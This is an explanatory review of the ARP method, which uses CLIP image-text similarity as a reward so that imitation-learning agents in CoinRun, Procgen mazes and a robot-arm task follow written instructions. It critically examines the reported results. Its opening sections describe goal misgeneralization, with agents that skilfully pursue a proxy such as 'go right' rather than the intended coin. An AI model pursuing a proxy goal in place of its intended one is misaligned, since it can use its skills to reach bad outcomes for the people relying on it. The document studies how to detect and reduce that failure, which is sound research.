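# Adaptive Return-conditioned Policy (ARP): image-text similarity as a reward for agents in unseen environments

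## What problem was ARP meant to solve?

Adaptive Return-conditioned Policy (ARP) is a method for training an agent (a program that chooses actions in a game or on a robot) to follow a written instruction in environments it did not see during training. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Guide Your Agent with Adaptive Multimodal Rewards*. At every step, ARP scores how well the current image matches the instruction, and the agent bases its actions partly on those scores. ARP is a form of imitation learning, in which an agent learns to copy the actions in recorded expert demonstrations. This avoids long and sometimes dangerous trial and error, but the recordings do not specify what the expert was trying to achieve.

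In CoinRun, a simple video game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) designed for *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, a character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles that kill on contact to reach a single coin at the far right. Suppose someone trains an agent to copy several hundred recorded expert runs. Every run ends at the coin and at the right-hand edge of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" fit the recordings equally well. The difference shows only when someone moves the coin. An agent that has learned "go right" will then dodge every obstacle and run straight past the coin. Kim and colleagues report that this often happens even when the agent is given the instruction to collect the coin.

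### Goal misgeneralization

This failure is called goal misgeneralization. Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), using agents that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. In their definition, an agent has learned to maximize a reward R and must now act in an environment that differs from the training one. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent gets low reward there because it "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward" R′. They call R the intended objective and R′ the behavioral objective. This can happen even when the reward is correct, unlike the more familiar failure in which designers write down the wrong reward.

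Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from a failure of capability. A CoinRun agent that gets stuck or dies in an unfamiliar level has lost its skills, whereas one that clears the level but finishes in the wrong place still has them. They consider goal misgeneralization potentially more dangerous because a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) give a small example in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Their agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers swapped in a partner that took the wrong order, the agent kept following and accumulated negative reward, although doing nothing or acting at random would usually have earned 0 or 1.

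Langosco and colleagues also offer a formal test. It compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what the agent did. On one explanation, the behaviour comes from an agent pursuing some reward function; on the other, it comes from a "device", a fixed rule that maps observations to actions with no goal behind it. Each explanation assigns the trajectory a probability, averaged over the possible rewards R or the possible devices d:

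$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here η is the weight given to each reward or device before the behaviour is observed. A policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and the agent explanation is, on average, more probable than the device explanation. The test gave the expected results in a small gridworld. For trajectories that headed for the goal's old position, the negative log-probability was 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation (lower means more probable). For trajectories that imitated a loss of skill, it was 72 under the agent explanation and 69 under the device explanation, so the agent explanation had a probability of only about 7%.

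Langosco and colleagues concede that a useful weighting over goals is hard to choose for the test and that its sums quickly become intractable in large environments. For CoinRun and the mazes, they inferred the goal from where the agent went.

An imitation learner has no reward to maximize, so the definition does not apply word for word to ARP. Shah and colleagues give a broader definition that covers any learning system. It also requires that the model be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little extra tuning would make it perform well. This requirement matters when interpreting experiments, because a low success rate does not show why an agent failed. An agent that misses a coin halfway up a level may be pursuing something else, or it may just be bad at reaching coins there.

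When should one expect the failure? Langosco and colleagues list two necessary conditions:

1. The training environment is diverse enough for the agent to acquire robust skills. Without that diversity, agents tend to memorize action sequences that break down in any new level.
2. Some proxy goal correlates with the intended goal during training and comes apart from it afterwards.

Most realistic tasks meet both conditions, but this does not guarantee that an agent learns the proxy. Whether it does depends on the inductive biases of the network and the training algorithm, meaning the kinds of solution they favour when several fit. Proxies have an advantage if they rely on simpler features or give more frequent feedback. For example, "go right" seems easier to learn than recognizing a small coin against changing backgrounds.

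Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) make the second condition more exact in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. These levels give no training signal against the proxy. When the coin is fixed at the end, almost all CoinRun levels are non-distinguishing. Langosco and colleagues found that more varied levels help, but someone has to build them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the agent that ignored a moved coin to explain goal misgeneralization.

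### Three games with a changed test

Kim and colleagues took three pairs of training and test environments from Langosco and colleagues and gave each a written instruction. The environments are variants of Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games in which software generates each level.

| Pair | Training | Test | Instruction | Rival rule that fits the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the far right | Coin at a random place | "The goal is to collect the coin." | Go to the end of the level |
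| Maze I | Yellow cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese at a random place | "Navigate a maze to collect the yellow cheese." | Go to the top right corner |
| Maze II | Yellow diagonal line at a random place | Red diagonal line and yellow gem, both at random places | "Navigate a maze to collect the line." | Go to the yellow object |

The original agents learned from rewards and had no instruction. In CoinRun, they generally ignored the relocated coin and continued to the end of the level. Going right and going to the end wall also coincide in training, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to test which one the agent was doing. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it walked through and kept going right. In Maze I, the agent, drawn as a mouse, went to the empty corner instead of the cheese.

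In Maze II, the target's position varies during training as well as testing, so the agent can identify it only by appearance. At test time, the agent must choose between a red line, which matches the target only in shape, and a yellow gem, which matches it only in colour. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. It also occasionally got stuck in a corner.

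The 89% is an error rate only if the agent was meant to collect lines, and Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralization only on that condition. In training, the target is always both yellow and a line, so the agent cannot tell from the reward which property matters. A person given the same test might well go for the gem. The instruction that Kim and colleagues added settles the question, because it names the line and does not mention colour. Maze II is therefore the clearest case of the three for using language, since the instruction contains a fact about the task that the training levels do not. The 89% comes from an agent trained by reinforcement learning, so it is not a baseline for agents that copy demonstrations.

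### Why telling the agent was not enough

If the demonstrations are ambiguous, the natural remedy is to tell the agent what task they demonstrate, as a text-conditioned policy does. This policy, π(*a*ₜ | *o*≤ₜ, *x*), chooses the action *a*ₜ at step *t* from the images so far, *o*≤ₜ, and an encoded instruction, *x*, that stays the same for the whole episode.

Kim and colleagues set out to improve on InstructRL, a text-conditioned policy that Liu, Lee and colleagues (2022) presented in *Instruction-Following Agents with Multimodal Transformer*. One transformer (a type of neural network that processes sequences) encodes the camera images together with the instruction. A second predicts the next action, which it learns to do by copying demonstrations. Liu and colleagues tested InstructRL on 74 simulated robot-arm tasks with good results. In one, the arm has to push coloured buttons in the order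 the instruction gives. With ten demonstrations per variation, InstructRL succeeded 97.8% of the time on instructions from training and 81.5% of the time on new ones.

Kim and colleagues argue that this design is limited because the policy receives the same text representation at every step, whatever the camera shows. When the agent enters a level where the coin is in an unfamiliar place, the text input stays the same, so it gives the agent no new guidance when the agent needs it. In their conference slides, they also object that the instruction never provides a different signal within one task.

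The complaint about a single task seems the stronger of the two. In the button task, the instruction also stays fixed throughout an episode, yet InstructRL uses it well. The instruction varies across that task's training demonstrations, and the scene does not show the order of the buttons, so a policy that ignores the text will copy the expert badly. In CoinRun, every demonstration has the same instruction, so a policy can ignore it and still match the expert's every move, and training does not penalize this.

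The word "static" also needs qualifying for InstructRL, because only the text input is constant. Liu and colleagues describe an encoder that processes image and text jointly, so the representation that reaches the policy changes with the image. In principle, the network could learn to compare the word "coin" with the picture of one, but nothing in the CoinRun demonstrations pushes it to do so.

ARP moves the comparison between image and instruction out of the policy and into a separate model. This model scores how similar each new image is to the instruction, and the policy receives that score, which changes with the scene.

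### The work ARP built on

The separate model is CLIP, developed by Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes it. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that map their inputs to vectors in one shared space. Radford and colleagues trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. For a batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction) of the N true pairings and lowers that of the N² − N false ones, so a picture and a sentence that describes it end up close together. CLIP is appealing for the coin problem because it learned what "coin" refers to from captions rather than from the demonstrations, where coins and right-hand edges always appear together.

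ARP also uses a return-conditioned policy, which chooses actions based on its observations and a target total reward. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) built one in *Decision Transformer*. They trained a network on recorded trajectories in which each step is labelled with the sum of the rewards still to come, so it learned which actions go with which sums. At test time, the user enters a desired total, and the program subtracts the reward earned after each step. In a toy example, they trained the network only on random walks through a graph, and it produced shortest paths when the target was set to the highest possible return. This method requires a reward at every step, which plain demonstrations lack, so ARP uses CLIP's similarity score as the reward.

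Kimin Lee of KAIST, the last author of the ARP paper, also co-authored Decision Transformer and InstructRL. His ARP co-authors Hao Liu and Lisa Lee also worked on InstructRL, so ARP's main baseline is largely the team's own earlier system. ARP's transformer policy reuses InstructRL's official code.

Kim and colleagues first presented the idea at a workshop of ICML 2023, a large machine-learning conference. The workshop paper was already titled *Guide Your Agent with Adaptive Multimodal Rewards*, but the method was called Multimodal Reward Decision Transformer. Its abstract does not mention goal misgeneralization. It gives a more practical motive, which is that instruction-following agents often need a diverse set of demonstrations that can be very expensive to collect or unavailable. The paper appeared on the preprint server arXiv in September 2023, and Kim and colleagues presented it at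 the NeurIPS conference on 12 December. By then the method was called ARP, and the abstract described it as a way to mitigate goal misgeneralization.

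## How does ARP turn an instruction into a signal the agent can follow?

ARP uses CLIP's similarity scores to label the demonstrations before training and to update the agent's target total at test time.

### From similarity to return

The score for one image is the cosine similarity between the vectors that CLIP assigns to the image *o*ₜ and the instruction *x*:

$$r(o_t,x)=\cos\big(f^{\text{vis}}(o_t),\,f^{\text{txt}}(x)\big)$$

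Here *f*ᵛⁱˢ and *f*ᵗˣᵗ are CLIP's image and text encoders. Kim and colleagues call the score a multimodal reward and note that the method could use any other pair of encoders and similarity measure. Because each score depends on a single image, it cannot capture a task whose success depends on earlier events, such as pressing the same button twice. They list this as a limitation and suggest scoring video clips instead.

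The next step is to label the demonstrations, which number 500 for CoinRun and 1,000 for the mazes. Each step *t* of a demonstration that ends at step *T* gets a return, the sum of the rewards from that step onwards:

$$R_t=\sum_{i=t}^{T} r(o_i,x)$$

Distant rewards count as much as immediate ones. Kim and colleagues divide all returns by 1,000 to stabilize training.

In an invented example, one demonstration reaches the coin in 60 steps and another takes 120, and every image in both has a similarity of 0.25. Their returns at the start are 60 × 0.25 = 15 and 120 × 0.25 = 30. Halfway through, the longer run also has a return of 15. The return is therefore roughly proportional to the number of steps left. This still holds if the similarity varies a little. If every score lies between 0.22 and 0.28, the short run's starting return is at most 16.8 and the long run's is at least 26.4.

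### Training the policy

ARP-DT, the transformer version of ARP, reads each demonstration as a sequence in which every image is followed by a return and an action:

$$\langle o_1,R_1,a_1,\;o_2,R_2,a_2,\;\dots,\;o_T,R_T,a_T\rangle$$

The ARP-DT policy receives four steps of this sequence at a time. The instruction is not in the sequence, so it affects the policy only through the reward. If two instructions gave identical scores on every image, the policy would receive the same input from both. To give the agent a new instruction, the user changes the sentence that CLIP compares with the images, without changing the policy.

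Training minimizes a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\mathrm{CE}(\hat a_t,a_t^{*})+\lambda\,(\hat R_t-R_t^{*})^2\Big]$$

The first part is the ordinary imitation loss. The cross-entropy, CE, is small when the policy gives a high probability to the expert's action *a*ₜ\*. The second part trains the network to predict the return *R*ₜ\*, before receiving it as input, from the images so far and the earlier returns and actions. The weight λ is 0.01 in CoinRun and 0.001 in the mazes.

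Return prediction substantially improves ARP's performance. Kim and colleagues measure performance with an expert-normalized score, the agent's success rate divided by that of a reinforcement-learning expert trained in the same kind of environment. Without return prediction, ARP scored 56.32% in the CoinRun test with unmodified CLIP and 56.28% with a version of CLIP fine-tuned on the demonstrations, so the quality of the reward made almost no difference. With return prediction, the two scores rose to 63.32% and 72.36%. Chen and colleagues had found no such benefit from predicting returns in Decision Transformer.

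Kim and colleagues conclude that the extra loss makes the policy sensitive to the return, so that it can follow the signal. The formulas allow another explanation. Each return equals the previous one minus the previous image's score, so to predict it, the network has to estimate that score from the image, which amounts to learning to reproduce CLIP's scoring. The network's representation of the scene may then contain more information about the coin, whether or not the policy uses the target return at test time. Training with return prediction and then holding the target constant during the test could separate the two explanations.

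The strong effect of return prediction is also a little surprising. If the predicted returns are also divided by 1,000, a return of 30 becomes 0.03, and its squared error can add only about 0.00001 to the loss at λ = 0.01. Yet test scores hardly changed when λ was varied from 0.001 to 1, staying between 61.6% and 63.3% with unmodified CLIP and between 71.7% and 73.4% with fine-tuned CLIP. Some of the unmodified-CLIP results varied by 10 points between runs, so the evidence that return prediction helps is much stronger for fine-tuned CLIP.

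### Acting at test time

In a new level there is no recorded return to supply, so the user has to choose one. The loop follows Decision Transformer:

1. Set the first target, *R*₁, to the 90% quantile of the returns in the training demonstrations, a value that about nine in ten of them do not exceed.
2. Give the policy the images, targets and actions in its four-step window, and carry out the action it predicts.
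3. Score the image *o*ₜ against the instruction and subtract the score from the target: *R*ₜ₊₁ = *R*ₜ − *r*(*o*ₜ, *x*).
4. Add the next image and the new target to the window, and repeat until the episode ends, after 500 steps at the latest.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that in return-conditioned methods a low target may lead the agent to imitate mediocre trajectories, while a high one may take the model outside its training data. The 90% quantile stays inside the data. For a robot-arm version of ARP, Kim and colleagues used the 50% quantile.

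ARP's formulas also imply a problem that Kim and colleagues do not report measuring. If rewards are positive, every extra step adds to the return, so a high target can favour long episodes over fast success. In the invented example, a target near 30 corresponds to behaviour like that of the 120-step run, even though the 60-step run is better and has a lower return. A reward of −1 for every step before the goal would give the faster run the higher return.

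The target return also cannot separate success from failure, because ARP's demonstrations all come from experts and end at the intended object. Decision Transformer's toy example used random walks, which included both good and bad routes with different returns. In ARP's data, a high return results from a long level, a slow expert or images that CLIP happens to rate highly.

The target can also fall below zero. At 0.25 per step, a target of 30 reaches zero after 120 steps, and an agent still wandering at the 500-step limit would have a target of about −95. With positive rewards, no demonstration contains a negative return, so the policy would be acting on a number unlike any in its training.

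CLIP computes the return from images that the agent has already seen, so the return contains no new observation of the level. Its main effect must be on which features of those images the policy relies on. Because the return rises and falls with how well the scene matches the instruction, the policy can use it as a cue that can still work when the coin has moved.

The return carries some history, because the current target equals the first target minus every score since the start. It can therefore give the policy some information about images that have left its four-step window, including a rough measure of how long it has been playing. The policy can also recover recent scores by comparing successive targets, but the differences are tiny. After division by 1,000, a rise in similarity from 0.25 to 0.28 changes the difference between successive targets by 0.00003. The score of the current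 image arrives one step late, because the program subtracts it only when forming the next target.

Kim and colleagues tested whether the content of the similarity score matters by replacing the instruction with an irrelevant sentence about the venue of the NeurIPS 2023 conference. The agent's performance fell sharply in both training and test environments, so ARP-DT does not ignore the return. The drop in the training environments is odd, though, because the images alone should be enough to copy the expert there. The irrelevant sentence seems to do harm, perhaps by adding noise that the policy comes to depend on, so using one is a poor substitute for removing the reward entirely. A sentence naming the wrong object in the scene would test more directly whether the agent follows the meaning of the words.

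### Fine-tuning the reward

CLIP learned from internet pictures, which look little like frames from a simple video game. Kim and colleagues worried that this difference would produce misleading rewards, so they also built ARP-DT+, a version that adapts CLIP to the demonstrations before labelling them. They freeze CLIP's weights and attach a small two-layer network, called an adapter, to each encoder. The final vector is a weighted sum of the adapter's output and CLIP's original features, which limits how far training on a few hundred demonstrations can move it from those features. Fine-tuning for CoinRun took about an hour and a half on one GPU.

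Two losses train the adapters. The first is meant to make the reward change smoothly as the agent makes progress. It comes from Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *VIP*, who trained an image encoder on videos of people performing everyday tasks. They treated each frame before the goal as costing one point, so that the similarity between a frame and an image of the goal would reflect the number of steps remaining. Kim and colleagues put the written instruction in place of the goal image. With VIP's signs, the loss is:

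$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VIP}}=-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(o_1,x)\big]+\log\mathbb{E}\big[\exp\big(r(o_t,x)+1-\gamma\,r(o_{t+1},x)\big)\big]$$

Here γ is a discount factor, which VIP sets to 0.98. The second term is large when an image scores too high compared with the next one, so training pushes later images to score higher than earlier ones. The first term raises the first image's similarity to the instruction, which keeps the scores from falling overall.

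The equation in the published ARP paper differs only in having a plus sign on the first term. Kim and colleagues describe the idea as attracting the first frame and the goal, but minimizing their printed version would push the first frame away from the instruction. The plus looks like a misprint, since the term has a minus sign both in VIP and in the objective that Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) derived in *LIV* for goals stated in language. It would have little influence anyway, because the term has a weight of only 0.02 at γ = 0.98.

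A larger problem is that the reward is a bounded similarity, so it cannot count down through dozens of steps. Kim and colleagues say that the loss makes the reward represent the steps remaining until the goal. For that to be literally true, each score would have to equal −1 plus γ times the next one. If the final image scored 1, the highest possible cosine, the image before it would have to score −0.02 and the one before that −1.02, which is below the lowest possible cosine.

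VIP avoids the problem by using a distance that has no upper limit. LIV keeps the cosine but divides it by 1 − γ so that it can serve as "a valid value function". At γ = 0.98, this stretches the range to between −50 and 50, enough for the longest discounted countdown. ARP's formula doesn't include this division. Its loss can still encourage scores to rise towards the goal, and Kim and colleagues show example trajectories from both training and test levels in which they do. The reward is best read as a rough indicator of progress.

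The second loss is meant to make the reward ignore distractions such as changing backgrounds. It is called an inverse-dynamics loss because it works backwards from two consecutive images to the action that connects them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IDM}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CE}\big(g(f^{\text{vis}}(o_t),\,f^{\text{vis}}(o_{t+1}),\,f^{\text{txt}}(x)),\;a_t^{*}\big)\big]$$

The small network *g* predicts the action from the encoded images and instruction. A background texture does not help it infer whether the agent jumped, so the loss favors adapters that discard the texture. A coin that stays still does not help either, so this loss alone does little to preserve it. The weighted sum still includes CLIP's original features, which offer some protection against losing the coin.

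Kim and colleagues add the two losses, with a weight of 1.5 on inverse dynamics in CoinRun and 2 in the mazes. They then tested each loss separately in CoinRun, with return prediction switched on throughout:

| Fine-tuning of CLIP | Training score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.58% ± 2.08 | 63.32% ± 2.01 |
| Inverse dynamics only | 89.24% ± 6.01 | 67.34% ± 2.66 |
| Temporal smoothness only | 90.28% ± 2.17 | 70.35% ± 1.01 |
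| Both | 90.28% ± 1.59 | 72.36% ± 3.48 |

Training scores barely change, so the gains are specific to levels where the coin is in a new place. Most of the improvement comes from temporal smoothness. The two losses add 4.0 and 7.0 points separately but only 9.0 together, so the results don't support Kim and colleagues' description of them as working synergistically. The last two rows also differ by less than the variation between runs.

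The adapters learn from the same ambiguous demonstrations as the policy. A reward trained to rise over the course of the CoinRun demonstrations could therefore come to measure progress to the right, which is the wrong goal the reward is supposed to correct. The higher test scores suggest that this did not dominate in CoinRun, but they do not establish that the fine-tuned reward tracks the coin alone.

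One more ablation bears on how much of the benefit comes from CLIP's knowledge of language. Kim and colleagues replaced CLIP with a smaller image-text model that they trained from scratch on the demonstrations, using the same two losses:

| Environment | Training score: fine-tuned CLIP | Training score: from scratch | Test score: fine-tuned CLIP | Test score: from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 90.28% | 77.08% | 72.36% | 62.48% |
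| Maze I | 75.47% | 18.87% | 36.13% | 32.52% |
| Maze II | 64.18% | 22.51% | 40.95% | 37.62% |

They take the losses as proof that pre-training is crucial. For training scores in the mazes the case is strong, with a drop of more than 56 points in Maze I. But the maze test scores, which are the ones that concern a changed goal, fall by less than four points, and in Maze II the gap is well within the variation between runs. (Training and test scores use different experts as their yardstick, so a test score above the training score does not mean that the agent succeeded more often in the test.)

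In CoinRun, a model trained from scratch on demonstrations that all have the same instruction cannot learn what "coin" refers to, because no other sentence is ever paired with a different picture. ARP still scored 62.48% in the test with rewards from such a model, about the same as the 63.32% it reached with unmodified CLIP. Some of what the reward contributes in CoinRun must therefore come from something other than the meaning of the instruction, possibly from the pressure to track progress through a level. ARP scored ten points higher with fine-tuned CLIP than with the from-scratch model. This gap shows the effect of CLIP's prior knowledge more clearly, since both models were trained with the same two losses, although they also differed in size.

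## Did ARP agents pursue the instructed goal in unseen environments?

In all three games, ARP agents reached the object named in the instruction more often than InstructRL agents did. Kim and colleagues conclude that ARP keeps agents from pursuing unintended goals. But they measured only how often agents succeeded, and an agent can succeed by accident or fail for lack of skill.

### The main comparison

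Kim and colleagues trained an expert for each game on 500 levels for 200 million steps, using a reinforcement-learning algorithm called phasic policy gradient. They recorded the experts' episodes as demonstrations and trained ARP and InstructRL to copy them. The test levels came from a set of 1,000 new levels with unfamiliar layouts and backgrounds and a changed target. Results are averages over three training runs.

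The expert-normalized scores compare the agent with the expert that produced the demonstrations on training levels, and with another expert, trained directly in the changed game, on test levels. A test score of 100% would therefore mean that an agent with no experience of moved coins collected them as often as an expert trained on them.

ARP-DT beat InstructRL in all three test environments, and ARP-DT+ did better still. Kim and colleagues show InstructRL's scores only in a bar chart, so the size of the gap is hard to state. ARP-DT+ scored 72.36% in CoinRun, 36.13% in Maze I and 40.95% in Maze II. In both mazes, it succeeded less than half as often as the test expert. It also fell well short of the expert it learned from in familiar mazes, where the target had not changed, so some of its test failures were probably due to a lack of skill rather than pursuit of the wrong goal.

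Kim and colleagues gave both methods the same pre-trained image encoder and transformer. They describe the main difference as the input, which is a changing return for ARP and fixed text for InstructRL. But ARP also uses CLIP, a second pre-trained model that InstructRL lacks, and it trains on an extra return-prediction loss that accounts for much of its advantage. The comparison therefore shows that ARP as a whole works better than InstructRL, but not that the gain comes from a signal that changes with the scene, which was the original argument for ARP. Giving InstructRL the CLIP features as an ordinary input would help to settle that.

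### New objects and new instructions

Kim and colleagues also tested agents on instructions they had not seen in training. In the first test, CoinRun-bluegem, agents trained to collect a coin received the instruction "The goal is to collect the blue gem" in levels where a blue gem appeared in a random place. In the second, Maze III, agents trained to collect a yellow diagonal line received an instruction to collect a red diagonal line in mazes that also contained a yellow gem and a red straight line.

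| Test | InstructRL | ARP-DT | ARP-DT+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun-bluegem | 63.99% ± 3.07 | 77.05% ± 2.09 | 79.06% ± 6.69 |
| Maze III | 21.21% ± 1.52 | 33.33% ± 4.01 | 38.38% ± 3.15 |

Both versions of ARP clearly beat InstructRL. Fine-tuning CLIP made little difference with the gem, where the gap between ARP-DT and ARP-DT+ was much smaller than the variation between runs.

Oddly, ARP-DT scored higher with the unfamiliar gem (77.05%) than with the coin it had trained on (63.32%). This might be because each score was divided by the success rate of a separate expert. If the gem expert was weaker than the coin expert, this would inflate the gem scores.

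Kim and colleagues do not report the experts' success rates, but their CoinRun scores suggest a rate of 99.5%. If three ARP-DT runs collected 61, 63 and 65 coins in 100 episodes each, and the expert succeeded 99.5% of the time, the normalized result would be 63.32% ± 2.01, exactly the published figure. Nearly all the other CoinRun test scores, including all three for the gem, also correspond to whole numbers of successes in 300 episodes if the expert's rate was 99.5%. If that is right, the gem and coin scores were divided by the same number, and normalization explains none of the difference between them. Perhaps the gem is easier to see, or easier to reach from where the levels place it.

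The gem test is also a weak test of following instructions, because the gem replaces the coin and leaves no other target in the level. An agent that picks up any small object would do well whatever the instruction. A much more informative test would put a coin and a gem in the same level and change only the instruction.

Maze III does offer a choice among three objects. An agent that headed for one at random would choose correctly a third of the time, and would sometimes get lost on the way. ARP-DT+'s 38.38% is probably better than random choice, given how often it failed even in familiar mazes. Counting which object each agent reached first would give a direct answer. Langosco and colleagues did this in Maze II and found that their agent preferred the yellow gem.

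There is also some doubt about how the Maze III agents were trained. According to the paper, they learned from Maze II demonstrations, which contain only a yellow line. But a table in the README of Kim and colleagues' code lists a Maze III training environment with a red line and a yellow gem. If that were correct, the agents would have seen red lines in training, and the test would be easier than the paper describes. The README is probably wrong, since it also lists a single dataset for both Maze II and Maze III, as the paper implies. The same table names a Maze II test environment that is missing from the README's list of supported types.

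### Goal images and a robot arm

One can show an agent a picture of its goal instead of describing it in words. Kim and colleagues built two agents that received a goal image from the test environment. One was a version of InstructRL that took the goal image as an extra input with each new frame. The other was a version of ARP whose reward came from the distance between CLIP's encodings of the current frame and the goal image.

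Both the ARP version with goal images and ordinary ARP-DT, which had only a written instruction, beat the InstructRL version in all three test environments. The two performed about equally well. The paper again gives these results only in bar charts.

This is useful evidence that turning a goal into a reward works better than supplying it as a fixed input, since both image-based agents received the same information about the goal. ARP's advantage is therefore not confined to language. However, only the ARP agent used CLIP to compare the images, which is a confound. The similar results for words and pictures are encouraging in practice, because someone must already have seen the new environment to provide a goal image, but not to write a goal. These results do not establish that a sentence conveys as much as a picture, because the policy's lack of skill may have limited both agents.

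The robot-arm experiment used Pick Up Cup, a task from the simulated benchmark RLBench in which the agent is instructed to grasp the red cup and lift it. Kim and colleagues trained agents on 100 demonstrations from a scripted policy, with the cup placed within 80% of the table's area, and tested them with the cup in the remaining 20%. For this task they built ARP on a recurrent world model, a network that learns to predict how a scene changes, and compared it with MV-MWM, an existing world-model method. They measured plain success rates over 500 episodes, averaged over four runs.

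With fine-tuned CLIP, success in the new area rose from 20.37% to 50.93%. ARP with unmodified CLIP did no better than MV-MWM in either area. Kim and colleagues suggest that handling objects requires finer control than playing a simple game.

The gain from fine-tuning is large, but it is weak evidence that language helped, because MV-MWM received no instruction. The version with unmodified CLIP received the same instruction as the fine-tuned version and gained nothing from it. Adapting the reward to the demonstrations made the difference, and may have given the policy a better measure of progress towards a grasp. The test also provides little evidence about whether agents pursued the wrong goal, because an arm that misses a cup in an unfamiliar position may be reaching for the old area or may be unable to position itself at the new one.

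### Accidental coins

The same ambiguity affects CoinRun, where the coin often lies in the path of an agent that is just running to the right. To measure how often this happens, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (*CoinRun*, 2023) wrote a simple policy that chooses at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down. It collected a randomly placed coin in 55.50% of levels. A standard reinforcement-learning agent, trained with the coin always at the far right, collected it in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels.

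Armstrong and colleagues then observed that the standard agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving to the right after passing it. In one episode, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. They attribute its small lead over the simple policy to its skill at avoiding monsters, lava and places where it could get stuck. An agent could therefore ignore the coin completely and still have a success rate near 60%.

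Another way to measure accidental successes is to make the coin invisible. When Shah and colleagues did this, their agent earned almost the same reward as before, so they infer that it had been hitting coins by chance on its way to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues used an invisible coin to estimate how often an agent that ignores the coin would miss it. Their trained agent missed the visible coin somewhat less often, so it may have had a slight tendency to collect coins. Still, both experiments show that a large share of the successes were accidental.

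ARP-DT's 63.32% and ARP-DT+'s 72.36% are not directly comparable with the simple policy's 55.50%, because ARP's scores have been divided by an expert's success rate and those of Armstrong and colleagues have not. Dividing the simple policy's score in the same way would give about 69%, higher than ARP-DT's, if the expert succeeded in only 80% of levels, but about 56% if it succeeded in 99.5%.

An expert trained on randomly placed coins may not be close to perfect. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained such an expert with a different algorithm. They then trained a controller to choose, at each step, between the expert's action and that of an agent trained only with the coin at the far right. The combination collected the coin more often than the expert alone, even though the expert had trained in that environment.

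If the reconstructed expert rate of 99.5% is correct, dividing by it barely changes the scores in Kim and colleagues' CoinRun test, and the raw success rates are about 63% for ARP-DT and 72% for ARP-DT+. ARP-DT would then be only a few percentage points above an agent that ignores the coin, while ARP-DT+ would have a more substantial lead.

Armstrong and colleagues' set-up differs too much from Kim and colleagues' for a firm comparison. Armstrong and colleagues allowed 1,000 steps per level and trained their standard agent on 100,000 levels, while Kim and colleagues allowed 500 steps and used demonstrations from 500 levels. An imitator with weaker skills would die more often and so reach fewer coins by accident. Armstrong and colleagues also note that their own scores differ considerably from those of Langosco and colleagues, who used a different baseline. Kim and colleagues do not report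 how often their own agents reached the coin by accident in their test levels, which is the relevant rate.

Agents probably reach the goal by accident less often in the mazes than in CoinRun, because a randomly chosen square usually lies off the route to the top right corner. ARP's lead over InstructRL in Maze I is therefore stronger evidence that it pursued the instructed goal than an equal lead in CoinRun would be. However, ARP scores much lower in the mazes, and nobody has measured the rate of accidental success there either.

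### Skill or goal?

Coins collected by accident inflate InstructRL's scores as well as ARP's, so they cannot easily explain why ARP did better. ARP-DT and InstructRL scored similarly in the training levels, which suggests that they were about equally skilled. If so, ARP's lead in the test should come from heading for the right object, as Kim and colleagues reasonably argue.

The weakness in this argument is that the test levels have new layouts and backgrounds as well as a moved coin. ARP may simply be better at transferring its skills to unfamiliar levels, which would help it survive longer and collect more coins whatever its goal. This concern is greater because the demonstrations covered only 500 levels, whereas Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000.

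A control experiment could separate the two effects by testing both agents in new levels with the coin still at the far right. If ARP and InstructRL did equally well there, ARP's lead with a moved coin would be much better evidence about the agents' goals. The experiment would not require training new agents, since Kim and colleagues' evaluation script already lets the user choose the environment type and switch to levels not used for the demonstrations.

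Recording how each episode ends would measure this more directly. Langosco and colleagues counted episodes in which the agent died or got stuck separately from those in which it missed the coin and reached the end of the level. If ARP agents miss the coin and reach the end less often than InstructRL agents, without dying or getting stuck more often, ARP has changed what the agent pursues. If ARP mainly reduces deaths, it has improved the agent's skill. A few cases would remain unclear, such as an agent that jumps for a coin on a high ledge and misses.

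ARP also allows a more specific test, because CLIP and the policy receive images separately. Researchers could erase the coin from CLIP's images but leave it in the policy's. If the agent then missed the coin much more often, that would show that the reward was steering it towards the coin. No change would suggest that the policy had learned to recognize the coin during training and no longer depended on the reward.

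Kim and colleagues' conference slides illustrate the claim with example videos of InstructRL and ARP playing the same games, rather than with such counts. Videos can show what an agent is heading for, as in Armstrong and colleagues' example of the agent at the wall, but a few chosen episodes cannot show how often the agent heads there.

### Evidence from hidden states

Besides measuring success rates, Kim and colleagues examined the policy's hidden states, the vectors that the transformer computes before it chooses an action. They reasoned that an agent with the right goal should have similar hidden states whenever it reaches the coin, even in different levels, and different hidden states when it succeeds and when it fails in the same level.

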